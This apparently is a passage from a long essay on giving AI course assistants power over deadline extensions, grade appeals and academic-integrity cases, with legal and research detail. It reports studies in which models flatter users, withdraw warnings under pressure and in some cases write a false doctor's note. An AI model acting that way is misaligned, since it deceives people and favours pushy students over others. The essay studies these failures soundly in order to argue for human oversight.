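An ordinary model from that study would therefore probably refuse the student a ten-day extension because she has no documents, and a fine-tuned one would probably grant it. Granting it is kinder, but an extension may not be what she needs. If the problem sets are weekly, set 5 will be due three days before her new deadline for set 4, and she'll come back from the funeral to two sets at once. Dr Shah might excuse her from set 4 and count the other seven. A good current model could suggest that too, but changing what counts towards a student's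 result is a much bigger power than moving a date, and few instructors would want software to use it without asking them first.

Writing the exception down wouldn't entirely solve the problem. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how models apply written policies, found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match, even when the rest of the case showed it didn't apply. If the rule said that bereaved students need no documents, a model making this mistake might waive the documents for a student who asks for extra time to go on a ski trip and mentions a funeral last year.

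### Students who ask well, ask twice or never ask

An assistant that weighs students' reasons could grant more exceptions to students who are good at presenting them. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) had four models handle returns under the ambiguous parts of Amazon's policy, while another model played customers with different personalities. Extraverted and neurotic customers got slightly better results, and agreeable ones slightly worse. The effects were tiny, with correlations of about 0.1 or less, but they favoured people who already tend to benefit from complaining.

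The assistant's own manner mattered more. Versions told to be very helpful refused the fewest requests, and those told to be direct refused the most. An instructor who adds "be very helpful" to make the assistant sound friendlier may unknowingly change the extension policy.

Students can also get help wording their requests. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) describes research in which models preferred AI-written text, including résumés written with AI help. A student who has a chatbot polish her request might therefore do better than one who writes it herself. Giving every student a chatbot might not make outcomes more equal. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them, and the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person.

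Persistence is probably a bigger advantage than style. When Borkakoty and colleagues reran the same cases, two runs of the same model reached the same outcome between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. If an assistant has a 30% chance of granting a particular request, a student who asks in three separate conversations has a 66% chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.7³). Dr Shah would remember that the student had asked yesterday. An assistant that can grant exceptions would need to keep its first decision and send any repeated request to a person.

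Students who never ask for an exception don't benefit from anyone's discretion. Some read "supporting documents required", take it literally and hand in whatever they have. Many of them are probably new to university and don't know that instructors bend rules. Supporters can reply that asking software is less embarrassing than asking a professor, and Berkeley did see requests surge when Flextensions made asking easier. But students have to know that an exception is possible before they can ask for one. The published rule should therefore say that the course can waive documents, whoever makes the decision.

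### Pressure, flattery and unverifiable claims

When a student asks for an exception, the students who met the deadline aren't in the conversation, and models tend to side with the person they are talking to. Researchers call this sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models, including some of the latest, from 17 companies. Every one gave users more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do than against it.

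Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent sixty models the same scripted conversations, in which a user pushed for something over four messages. Newer models gave in less often. In a second set of scripts, Anthropic's models gave in 7% of the time, OpenAI's 38% and Meta's 58%.

Much of that difference came from one gentle script, in which a user who is leaving nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop asks, "can you just be happy for me?" Models gave in 83% of the time, including every GPT-6 model tested. They mostly said nothing false, but withdrew their warnings and apologised for them. Parikh points out that a reasonable person might do the same. An assistant with power over deadlines could show the same kindness by granting an extension to a student who pleads, but the next student, who doesn't plead, wouldn't get one.

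A student may not need to plead for an exception. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that asserting a wrong answer swayed them more than appealing to an authority did. If that carries over to course assistants, telling one "the documents rule doesn't apply to problem sets" might work better than telling it "Professor Lee already agreed."

Telling the assistant to be firm can also make it cold. In *FIGS* (2026), an instruction to prioritise accuracy made all eight models less sycophantic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it also made seven of them more likely to reply coldly. About half of the new cold replies were severe. A course that used such an instruction to stop students talking their way into extensions might hurt a student whose grandmother had died.

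A better defence is to separate the conversation from the decision. One model could talk to the student and fill in a plain record, and a second model that never sees her messages could decide from that record. Pleading and flattery would then have less effect, but the record would leave out details that might justify an exception. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) also warns that merely reordering the rules in a policy can change a model's decision.

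None of this helps the assistant find out whether the grandmother has died. Supporters can fairly say that Dr Shah usually can't find out either, and that documents prove less than they used to. One of Parikh's scripts asked for a doctor's note covering a sick day the user hadn't taken, and some models wrote it. But an instructor can still ask a question that depends on knowing the student, and a student may find it harder to lie to someone she'll see in class. Capping how much time an assistant can give without evidence is more useful than having it try to detect lies.

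### A precedent for 400 students

If the assistant doesn't require documents from one bereaved student, the rest of the class may hear about it in the group chat by that evening. The next student who loses a grandparent can reasonably expect the same treatment, and so can one who has lost a close friend, a case the assistant didn't consider when it made the first exception.

An assistant that doesn't remember its decisions will eventually contradict them, but one that does may apply them to cases they don't fit. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists this second problem among the risks of giving agents a memory. For example, an agent that has given full refunds for lost parcels may start giving them to customers who signed for theirs.

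Supporters can answer that following precedent makes discretion fair, and that 400 students are better off with one consistent, generous practice than with eight teaching assistants each following their own. This is a good reason to keep a record of exceptions, without names, for staff to consult, but a weaker reason to let the assistant set the precedents. The first decision of a new kind deserves the most thought because it commits the course to many later ones. Once Dr Shah has waived the document requirement for a second bereaved student, she can publish the waiver as a rule, and ordinary code can apply it.

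### Recommending an exception to a person

As a compromise, the assistant could recommend an exception, with reasons, and a person could grant it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) supports a similar approach in child welfare, where caseworkers discuss unclear cases with colleagues and supervisors. It concludes that language models can't reproduce that process on their own and that tools using them should keep human discretion central.

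But a recommendation can anchor the person who reads it, much as the suggested marks anchored the Greek teachers. A tired instructor who reads "recommend refusal" might well refuse. Having the assistant recommend only approvals wouldn't avoid this, because staff would soon take the absence of a recommendation as a no.

It would be better for the assistant to include the best honest case for an exception with every request it passes on. It could ask every student the same few questions, so that the case depends less on how well the student writes. Sycophancy would also do less harm, because Dr Shah knows that everything the assistant sends her is written in the student's favour. She has to supply the reasons against an exception herself, such as the marking schedule and what she told the last student who asked.

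For the bereaved student, the note might read:

> She asks for ten days on problem set 4 and already has two. She says her grandmother has died, but she has no documents and I can't confirm it. The documents rule is there to discourage invented reasons, and a certificate may take longer to arrive than the extension lasts. You waived documents for one bereaved student last term. Problem set 5 is due three days before the date she wants, so you could also excuse set 4.

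Dr Shah could decide from this in a few minutes, or phone the student first. The note gives her a reason the student didn't think of for excusing the set, and it shows which facts nobody has checked. If she agrees with every such note about a bereavement, she can change the published rule so that the next bereaved student doesn't have to wait for her.

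## Grade disputes and the right to a human judgement

Dr Shah can give a bereaved student ten more days without changing anyone else's result. Raising one essay from 62 to 68 is different, because every other student with a 62 could fairly ask why theirs stayed the same. Students still need a way to question a mark. Someone may have added the marks wrongly, the marker may have misapplied the rubric, or the student may disagree with the marker about the quality of the work. An assistant can help with each complaint, but a person should decide it.

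### When the marks don't add up

In the statistics course, a student's four answers earned 7, 8, 6 and 9 marks, but the recorded total is 28 instead of 30. Ordinary code should do the adding, although language models are quite good at it. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) had six models mark written answers in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. The only addition mistake they report came from the smallest model, in 333 submissions.

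It's harder to find out why the total is wrong. The missing two marks could be a late penalty, or the marker may have lowered an 8 to a 6 on the script and updated only the total. The assistant can check for a penalty, and a teaching assistant can look at the script. If the four marks are right, the assistant prepares the change to 30 and a member of staff approves it, which takes a minute and makes that person responsible for the new mark.

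The assistant should also check the other 399 students' totals, since a faulty spreadsheet formula rarely affects only one person. Waiting for complaints would miss most such errors in exams. *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (2025), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, points out that most students never see their exam scripts. A student who sees only "28" cannot check the addition. Some totals will be too high, so the course should say in advance whether a correction can lower a mark.

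### When the marker misapplied the rubric

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) includes the rubric for an exam question about faulty C++ code. Students could earn three marks for identifying the problem, three for explaining that the code would call itself forever, and two for describing the correct syntax. Suppose a student wrote "it keeps copying itself" and got no marks for the explanation.

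The assistant can show him the criterion and put it beside his sentence for the marker to see. That might be enough if the marker missed the sentence or used last year's rubric. But if the marker read the sentence and thought it too vague, checking whether the marker followed the rubric won't settle the dispute. Someone has to judge how good the answer is and decide whether those four words deserve three marks, one or none.

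In the Ljubljana study, five of the six models agreed with the teaching assistants about whether an answer met a criterion between 85% and 90% of the time, and the smallest agreed 75% of the time. The models had a detailed rubric and up to ten marked examples for each question. A model that disagrees with the staff on at least one criterion in ten can usefully pick out answers for a second look, but it would make many wrong corrections if it acted alone. Most of the models were also more generous than the staff on hard questions, so an assistant that gave its own opinion could easily give a student false hope.

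### The essay that got 62

A student who got 62 for an essay and thinks it deserves 68 probably has more than one complaint. Suppose he writes that the marker accused him of ignoring sampling bias, though he discusses it on page 4; that the rubric rewards using two data sets, which he did; and that his argument is too original for a 62. The assistant can find the passage on page 4 and quote the rubric. It should pass on the point about originality in the student's own words, because searching the documents won't settle it.

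The assistant shouldn't suggest a new mark. Given the OpRaise results, a mark of 67 from an AI would prove little, and it could still anchor whoever reviews the essay. The marker should look at page 4 first. If she did miss the passage, she can reconsider the mark herself. If the dispute is only about originality, another academic should read the essay without knowing that it got 62 or that its author wants 68.

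Many universities don't offer that second reading, and the assistant should tell the student if theirs doesn't. *Free speech* (2026), a case summary from the OIA, the student complaints ombudsman, describes a university that did. A student who had failed a core module claimed that the markers had departed from the criteria because of the political views in the work. Staff had already marked and moderated the work properly, but the university asked another academic with relevant expertise to review it anyway. The reviewer found the same faults as the first two markers and thought the mark reasonable. The OIA rejected the complaint and called the extra review good practice.

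### Academic judgement in England and Wales

The OIA could not have raised that student's mark even if it had disagreed with all three academics. Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes a complaint from the OIA's remit "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". The words "to the extent" allow the OIA to examine any parts of a complaint that do not relate to academic judgment.

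OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* limits academic judgement to matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", so a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. Decisions about marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally qualify. Decisions about the facts of the case, the handling of evidence, the fairness of procedures, signs of bias, or whether an academic gave an opinion outside their own field don't.

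The division is fairly practical. An ombudsman can't say whether an essay on sampling bias is worth 62 or 68 without acting as a statistics examiner, but they can find out that the second marker never received the essay without knowing any statistics. If nobody outside the university could look into that, its marking rules would protect students only when the university chose to follow them. In an OIA case from April 2026, a student called a dissertation mark unfair. The OIA didn't reconsider the mark, but it checked that the markers had followed the university's process and had given enough reasons.

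The boundary of academic judgement is not always clear. Gatehouse Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the student in a High Court case about plagiarism, concludes in *Higher education Academic judgment in student appeals* (2013) that no type of question is automatically academic judgement and that each case must be decided separately. Perlen's *A Doctrinal Analysis of the Academic Judgment Immunity within Higher Education* describes the whole immunity as opaque, with no single legal definition or test.

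The OIA is also rewriting its rules, and the new ones should take effect in autumn 2027. Dickinson writes in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity* that the draft describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. Independent Higher Education (IHE, 2026), which represents smaller providers, told the consultation that this wording was clearer but that it wanted more detail on where academic judgement ends and procedural fairness begins. The draft would also cut the time a student has to complain from twelve months to six.

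### The MBA student who suspected AI

OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a July 2025 case about whether AI had written feedback on an MBA student's dissertation. The student thought the comments were too generic to be useful, and an AI detection tool had labelled part of them as AI-generated. The student asked the university to reconsider the work and provide more detailed feedback.

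The university replied that nobody had used AI. Its markers worked from a standard scheme and a set template, which would explain the generic comments, and the tone didn't change between the passages the detector flagged and the rest. The OIA rejected the student's complaint. It thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the dissertation than to an unreliable detector, and it treated the complaint about feedback quality as a challenge to academic judgement. Two people had marked the work, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

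The university won largely because a member of staff could describe marking the dissertation and the university's other evidence supported that account. A marker who had used a drafting tool would have had to give a different account, and the OIA did not decide that AI-written feedback would have been acceptable.

### Whether AI marking could cost universities this protection

*AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (October 2026), from the British higher education policy site Wonkhe, argues from that case that the law protects a mark because an expert looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't dispute the view, but can dispute whether anyone formed one, because "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact. Once software drafts the marks, the university has to show that the person who approved them used their own judgement. Its defence gets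 weaker as markers skip more of the thinking to save time.

The part about facts seems right, and the facts may become easier for students to prove. The MBA student had only a detector's guess about prose style. A student whose department uses AI drafts might be able to point to a log showing that the marker approved fifty essays in twelve minutes, which is much stronger evidence and would make the marker's word count for less.

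It's less clear that academic judgement itself disappears. The OIA's current definition depends on the matter being decided, and an essay's mark needs an expert's opinion whether or not the essay got one. On that reading, the OIA still couldn't award the student a 68 if software had produced the 62. It could find that the university had promised an expert's judgement and not delivered it, and recommend that an academic mark the essay properly. University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* fits Wonkhe's argument better because it defines academic judgement by the knowledge and expertise that "members of University staff and external examiners draw upon". That definition protects little if no member of staff drew on any expertise. The OIA's draft wording, which refers to "someone", may have a similar effect.

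A university could reply that markers have always influenced each other. In many departments the second marker sees the first marker's number, and people still regard the agreed mark as a human judgement. That argument is sound for a lecturer who reads the essay and moves a few marks towards the AI's draft, but not for one who never opens the essay. Most real cases will probably fall between these two, and no ombudsman's decision seems to have settled yet which of them count as human judgement.

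So universities would probably lose less than Wonkhe's title suggests. Outsiders wouldn't set marks, but universities could no longer end a complaint by citing "academic judgement" and would have to show how the marker reached the mark. The safest evidence would be a mark the lecturer recorded before seeing the AI's.

### European rules on AI marking

The European Union regulates the software as well as the decision. Its AI Act lists systems intended "to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk, in the wording reproduced by Limante (2026) in *AI in Education*. High-risk systems are legal, but the supplier must assess and document them and design them for human oversight, and the university must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*.

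A tool can fall into the high-risk category even if a lecturer makes the final decision. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, includes software that analyses assignments counting towards a final evaluation and proposes grades. Canvas's Grading Assistance fits that description closely when instructors use it for summative work.

Article 6 of the Act makes an exception for systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, improve work a person has already finished, or look for patterns in past decisions, as long as they don't materially influence the outcome. The Commission's examples include a calculator that works out a weighted average from existing marks, and a tool that detects when an instructor suddenly marks one group more harshly than usual and leaves a person to investigate.

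In the statistics course, a program that adds 7, 8, 6 and 9 would almost certainly qualify for the exception. An assistant that collects the disputed essay, the rubric and the student's reasons might count as preparatory. If it also recommended a 67, it would be proposing a grade, and the exception would be very hard to claim.

The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which roughly means processing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) warn that educational systems often do this. A tool that only adds up four marks doesn't evaluate the student, but one that compares an essay with what that student would be expected to write probably does. Article 6, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, also requires a supplier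 that relies on the exception to write down its reasons before releasing the system.

Universities could take on the supplier's duties by accident. Internet Policy Review describes an imaginary university that approves a tool for drafting feedback, then receives an update that lets it propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software is now doing a different job, and the article argues that the university should approve it again. If a university itself turns a low-risk tool into a high-risk one, Article 25 of the Act makes it the provider, with the provider's obligations. A department that built its own Canvas agent to answer questions should check this before having it suggest marks.

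Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to face a decision that software makes alone if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

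The Ljubljana course came close to that arrangement. Students gave or withheld consent for each of five assignments, and about 94% agreed. For those who agreed, a model's mark stood unless the student asked for a human review. People marked the written answers of students who refused, and refusing did not affect their grade. A few homework answers may not matter enough to trigger Article 22, but a final exam or dissertation could.

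### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened this part of it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which describes the change as a move from a "prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British university therefore has more freedom to let software set a mark, but it must give students a way to challenge the mark.

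The rules apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets a fairly demanding test for such involvement. The person must have the authority and training to change the outcome, and must consider the relevant information before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. Designing the system isn't enough either, so writing the rubric doesn't count as involvement in marking each script. The ICO lists awarding grades among the decisions that may be significant.

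The same guidance distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a person has already set, as when a shop's computer rejects a type of payment card. By that reasoning, adding four marks or granting everyone two days under a published rule probably isn't an automated decision in the legal sense, but choosing between a mark of 62 and one of 68 is.

The United States seems to have no general federal counterpart to Article 22. A federal privacy law, FERPA, lets students ask a university to correct inaccurate records and gives them a hearing if it refuses. This would help the student with 28 marks instead of 30, but it doesn't let a student argue that an essay deserved a higher mark. Courts mostly stay out of such arguments. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), about a student the university had dismissed, the Supreme Court told judges to respect an academic decision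 unless it departed so far from academic norms that those responsible evidently hadn't exercised professional judgement. An American student could try to use that exception against a mark nobody had really considered, much as Wonkhe expects British students to do, but a case about a single essay would be hard to win.

### 185 appeals in a programming course

Aytutuldu and colleagues conducted a rare study of a whole course marked by language models, in which students could object to their marks. In autumn 2024, models marked the quizzes, midterm and final exam in a second-year programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey. Students typed up their handwritten answers, and another program compared the two versions to catch anyone who had changed their answers to improve them. Students who disagreed with a mark filled in a form. The researchers then gave the objection to a language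 model, along with the question, rubric, answer and first evaluation, and sent the student its reply.

Students submitted 185 appeals from about 850 papers, and 137 of them (74%) changed the mark. The average mark for appealed work rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. Since 48 marks stayed the same, the others must have changed by about 17 points on average. Quiz marks rose most, probably because most quizzes had only one question, so a single mistake could ruin the score.

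The 74% covers only the marks students chose to appeal, presumably the ones that looked most wrong, so it can't be read as the error rate for all papers. If every appeal concerned a different paper, marks were changed on about 16% of all papers. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 665 papers that weren't appealed also had wrong marks. If one in ten did, about 24% of all papers had a wrong mark, and if half did, about 55%.

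Some errors were also very unlikely to reach an appeal. Few students complain that they got too many marks, and some who got too few won't complain either. In research that Dickinson cites, 36% of students said their biggest barrier to complaining was doubt that it would make a difference, and a quarter feared consequences for their grades or their relations with staff. So a low number of appeals doesn't prove that the marking is good, just as a low rate of escalation didn't prove that the Michigan hints were good.

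Some of the 137 changes may not have been corrections, either. A model reviewed each objection after reading the student's argument for more marks, so sycophancy may explain some of the increases. Aytutuldu and colleagues don't make clear how far a person checked the new marks. They had two people mark the same final-exam question from 30 papers. The two disagreed substantially, averaging about 7 and 9 out of 15, so even in programming it isn't simple to say whether a mark is wrong.

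The choice of model affected grades about as much as appealing did. GPT-4o gave the 73 final exams an average of 36.1, and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave the same exams 43.6. The 7.5-mark difference equals the average gain from appealing a final exam, so some successful appeals may only have corrected for the university's choice of model. Newer models probably make fewer outright mistakes, but a department would still have to check whether two of them are equally strict.

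In a survey of 49 students at the end of the course, 43 opposed using the system again and none expressed confidence in its fairness, though 22 found its feedback helpful. The Ljubljana students became more favourable to AI marking over their term, but felt strongly that it would be unacceptable without a human review on request. The two courses differed in too many ways to attribute the difference in attitudes to human review alone. But the Ljubljana students could always ask a person to check their marks. Offering this takes little staff time if the marking is good, though Poličar and colleagues don't report how many students asked.

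### Whether the system that marked the work should hear the appeal

There is a decent case for letting an AI course assistant handle appeals against its own grades. Instructors often reconsider their own marks, and most students would rather have an answer tonight than in three weeks. A student who is nervous about challenging a professor may find it easier to challenge a program. If appeals take almost no staff time, instructors can invite many more of them and find mistakes that would otherwise remain.

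But a second evaluation from the same model isn't very independent. In the Turkish course, the model saw the first evaluation and the student's objection together. The earlier evaluation could bias it toward the old mark, and the objection could bias it toward a new one, largely regardless of the answer's quality. Another company's model might well make the same mistakes, as happened in the OpRaise tests.

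In grade disputes, a person should approve increases as well as refusals. Letting software grant requests but never refuse them was a good compromise for deadlines, because giving one student two extra days takes nothing from the others. But if software raises marks for everyone who argues well, students who keep quiet end up with lower marks for equally good work.

The system can still prepare the appeal. It can re-read the answer, list any criterion on which its two evaluations differ, and find the passage the student mentions. The reviewer should mark the disputed answer before seeing any of this, then use it to check for things she missed. At ten minutes each, 185 appeals would take about 31 hours, spread over the course's eleven assessments. That is a lot of work, but far less than marking 850 papers. A department that can't spare the time has probably automated more marking than it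 can take responsibility for.

When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should also check whether the same mistake affected anyone else. Some of the Turkish students complained that they had received no credit for partly correct answers. If the software had misapplied one criterion, it had probably done so for the whole class. The university could then have re-marked that question for everybody, including the students who never filled in the form.

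## Integrity cases and what the assistant should do with what it knows

In an integrity case, unlike a dispute over a mark, the university starts the process, and the student could lose her place on the course rather than a few marks. The assistant may also already have relevant information, because students talk to it about their work and sometimes tell it things they wouldn't tell a member of staff.

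### The steps of an integrity case

*Disciplinary procedures*, guidance from the OIA, the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales, covers a case from suspicion to appeal. Universities name the stages differently. The University of Oxford's *Academic Disciplinary Procedure* (2026), in force since September, for example, has an initial consideration, a formal consideration by a Proctor (a senior officer who handles student discipline), a determination and an appeal.

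Suspicion often begins when a marker notices an invented reference or an essay unlike the student's other work. In the second case, the OIA expects the marker to give examples from that other work. An assistant is more useful before this point, because it can tell students what an assignment allows. The University of Iowa warns students that expectations about AI vary by instructor, assignment, department and college, and advises them to ask before submitting if they aren't sure. A course assistant that has the assignment's instructions can answer at any hour, and pass the question to the instructor if the instructions are vague.

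Not every suspicion needs a formal case. In one OIA example, a first-term student quotes course materials without quotation marks. His tutor meets him, concludes he didn't know how to reference, explains the rules and keeps a record. Oklahoma State University's *AI Misuse Guidelines for Instructors* similarly recommends a private conversation that assumes good intentions, with a second member of staff present. A person should have that conversation, because the student's explanation may settle the matter and whoever hears it needs the authority to accept it.

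If the case continues, the university must tell the student in writing what it suspects and why, and give her the evidence. Software can collect drafts and submission times for this. *AI in academic investigations*, by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, advises universities to tell students how AI tools were used in an investigation and to let them challenge the results. So if an assistant wrote a timeline from the drafts and submission times, the student should also get the files it used.

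The student then answers the allegation. The assistant can explain the procedure and remind her to look for notes and earlier drafts, but it is poorly suited to helping her prepare a defence if staff can read the conversation. It should direct her to independent support, such as the students' union, as OIA guidance recommends.

People should decide whether misconduct occurred. The university has to show that it more likely happened than not, and the student doesn't have to disprove it. If an assistant wrote "probable breach" at the top of the file, it could anchor the panel's judgment, much as a draft mark anchors a marker's.

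For penalties, the OIA suggests keeping anonymised records of past decisions so that panels stay consistent, and an assistant could search these for similar cases. The assistant shouldn't recommend a penalty, because a search for the usual one can miss a student's circumstances. In another OIA example, a panel considered making a final-year student retake an exam the following year, but his visa would have expired by then, so the panel let him resit in the summer.

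If the student appeals, someone who had no earlier part in the case has to consider the appeal. The assistant can tell the student the deadline and the permitted grounds, without guessing at her chances.

### Three complaints about AI use

The OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct, published in July 2025, summarises six complaints. One is from the MBA student who suspected that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. Three others concern students whose universities found they had misused AI.

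The OIA upheld a complaint from an international student. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, had reported substantial amounts of AI-generated text in the student's coursework. The university called the student to a viva, an oral examination on the work, and decided they didn't understand it well enough to have written it. It gave them zero and told them to resubmit. The student said they had trouble remembering the work because so much time had passed before the viva. They had used Grammarly, a writing tool, but believed the rules allowed it because English wasn't their first language.

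The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva and, against its own procedures, hadn't invited the student to respond to the allegation in writing or in person. The examiners asked about the subject but not about how the student had worked on the assignment. The university then relied on the viva alone and didn't properly explain its finding or its choice of penalty. The OIA recommended that the university offer to consider the case afresh, but it didn't decide that the student was innocent. In its casework note, the OIA adds that examiners should usually allow for how long ago the student did the work, which seems fair to students who have to explain their own work months after writing it.

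The OIA partly upheld a complaint from another international student whose work Turnitin had also flagged. A panel had found that the student used AI without acknowledging it and colluded with someone else. The OIA accepted the finding of collusion because the other person's help went beyond what the proofreading policy allowed. But the university couldn't show what evidence the panel had used to reach its finding about AI. It hadn't looked at notes or drafts, although its procedures said it would ask for them, and it hadn't considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

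The university had also misreported the student's words. It said the student had admitted in the viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase, but in the full transcript the student had only described using Google to find synonyms.

The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who told examiners in a viva that they had used AI to help write their dissertation. The submission form had asked about AI use, but the student hadn't declared it, and the university gave them zero. The student was disappointed to get no credit for honesty. The OIA found the penalty proportionate. The university had considered the admission, the student's draft notes, and their written and spoken replies to the allegation. It also had a clear AI policy, which it had drawn to the student's attention during an earlier misconduct case.

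According to the OIA's *Annual Report 2025*, 61% of academic disciplinary complaints were "Not Justified", so universities lose less often than cases like the first two might suggest. The report also says that generative AI hasn't been an area of rapid growth in the OIA's casework.

### How often detectors are wrong

The best-known figure about AI detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, probably because they treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often choose more predictable words. The figure is now historical, but people still cite it as current evidence. Do (2026) cited it in August in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, and Goldbach (2026) repeated it in November in *Universities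 cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*.

The best commercial detectors now do far better on text that a person wrote unaided. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. The passages came from established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, whose prose may not resemble a first-year essay.

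Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used writing closer to students' own, from applications to an American master's programme. On strict settings, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of people who applied before ChatGPT, and Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence that the detectors made more mistakes about international applicants.

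Results for one detector don't carry over to another. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Telling a panel only that a lecturer "used a detector" therefore gives it very little information.

These tests also leave out students who write an essay themselves and then have AI improve the wording. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash polish the abstracts of published papers. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on the course's rules, which detectors don't check. The detectors caught at most about 4% of AI-written versions that had been put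 through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text. A student who openly polishes her own essay may be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then hides it.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students broke the rules. Suppose the statistics course runs 400 essays through a detector. Forty (10%) break the rules, and the detector flags 32 of those (80%). It also flags about 7 of the other 360, a false-alarm rate of 2%, so nearly one in five flagged students has done nothing wrong. If only 8 essays (2%) broke the rules, about 6 flags would be right and 8 wrong.

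Permitted uses of AI can make this much worse. If 100 of the 360 honest students had polished their essays with AI, as their course allowed, and the detector flagged 40% of those essays, it would wrongly flag 40 students from that group alone. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) discusses a plagiarism-detection company's report that 10% of submissions were more than 80% AI-written, and also notes that a high score could reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

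A second AI-detector flag on the same student may add little evidence, because a writing style that wrongly triggers a detector once may well do so again. *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes an autistic student who got zero after a panel decided that they had used AI. The student said the software had also flagged an earlier essay, and that the university had later agreed they hadn't used AI for it. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered the later case and found no misconduct. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports a small difference in how often a detector flagged Reddit posts, at 1.9% for probably autistic writers and 1.5% for others. But the detector was from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

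Some universities have stopped using AI detectors, according to Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). Their markers then have to rely on instinct, which is probably worse. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When the officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, they were wrong about a third of the time.

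A tested detector can reasonably prompt a closer look at an essay, as long as nobody treats its score as a finding of misconduct. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept and choose a tool that meets it. Of the tools they tested, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. A course assistant shouldn't give students a detector's result, because "Your essay looks AI-written" is an accusation, and it would reach the student before any person had read her work.

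### A student confesses to the assistant

The student in the statistics course mentioned in passing that she had broken the rules by using AI on her last essay, and no staff member knows about it.

There are serious reasons for the assistant to tell the instructor. Other students followed the rule, and some got lower marks as a result. The OIA says universities have a responsibility to investigate concerns that could affect academic standards, and many people would expect a human teaching assistant who heard the same thing to pass it on. A plain admission is also better evidence than a detector score, so it would be odd for a university to ignore admissions while investigating work flagged by a detector. On a nursing course, a student who passes without earning it could eventually harm a patient.

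The case for confidentiality is that students confess to the assistant because they don't expect it to report them, and after the first student gets a misconduct letter, the rest will take their questions to a private chatbot. The university would then catch a few of its most candid students but hardly anyone who cheats carefully. It would also lose conversations that prevent cheating, such as one with a student who has fallen behind and wants to know how much AI help the rules allow. University of Sydney's *AI education platform Cogniti goes global on Microsoft Marketplace* (2026), about a platform on which instructors build AI agents for their courses, says that students and educators need to trust that conversations remain confidential.

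Tutoring and informing also conflict within a single conversation. A student might say, "I didn't understand any of it, so I got ChatGPT to do it." This helps a tutor see where to start teaching, but it could also be used to report the student. If the university designs the assistant to draw out such remarks for teaching and then uses them for discipline, it has misled the student.

The assistant could also easily misunderstand the student. She may have used a permitted grammar checker, or be talking about another course. An automatic report would start an investigation based on a model's reading of one sentence.

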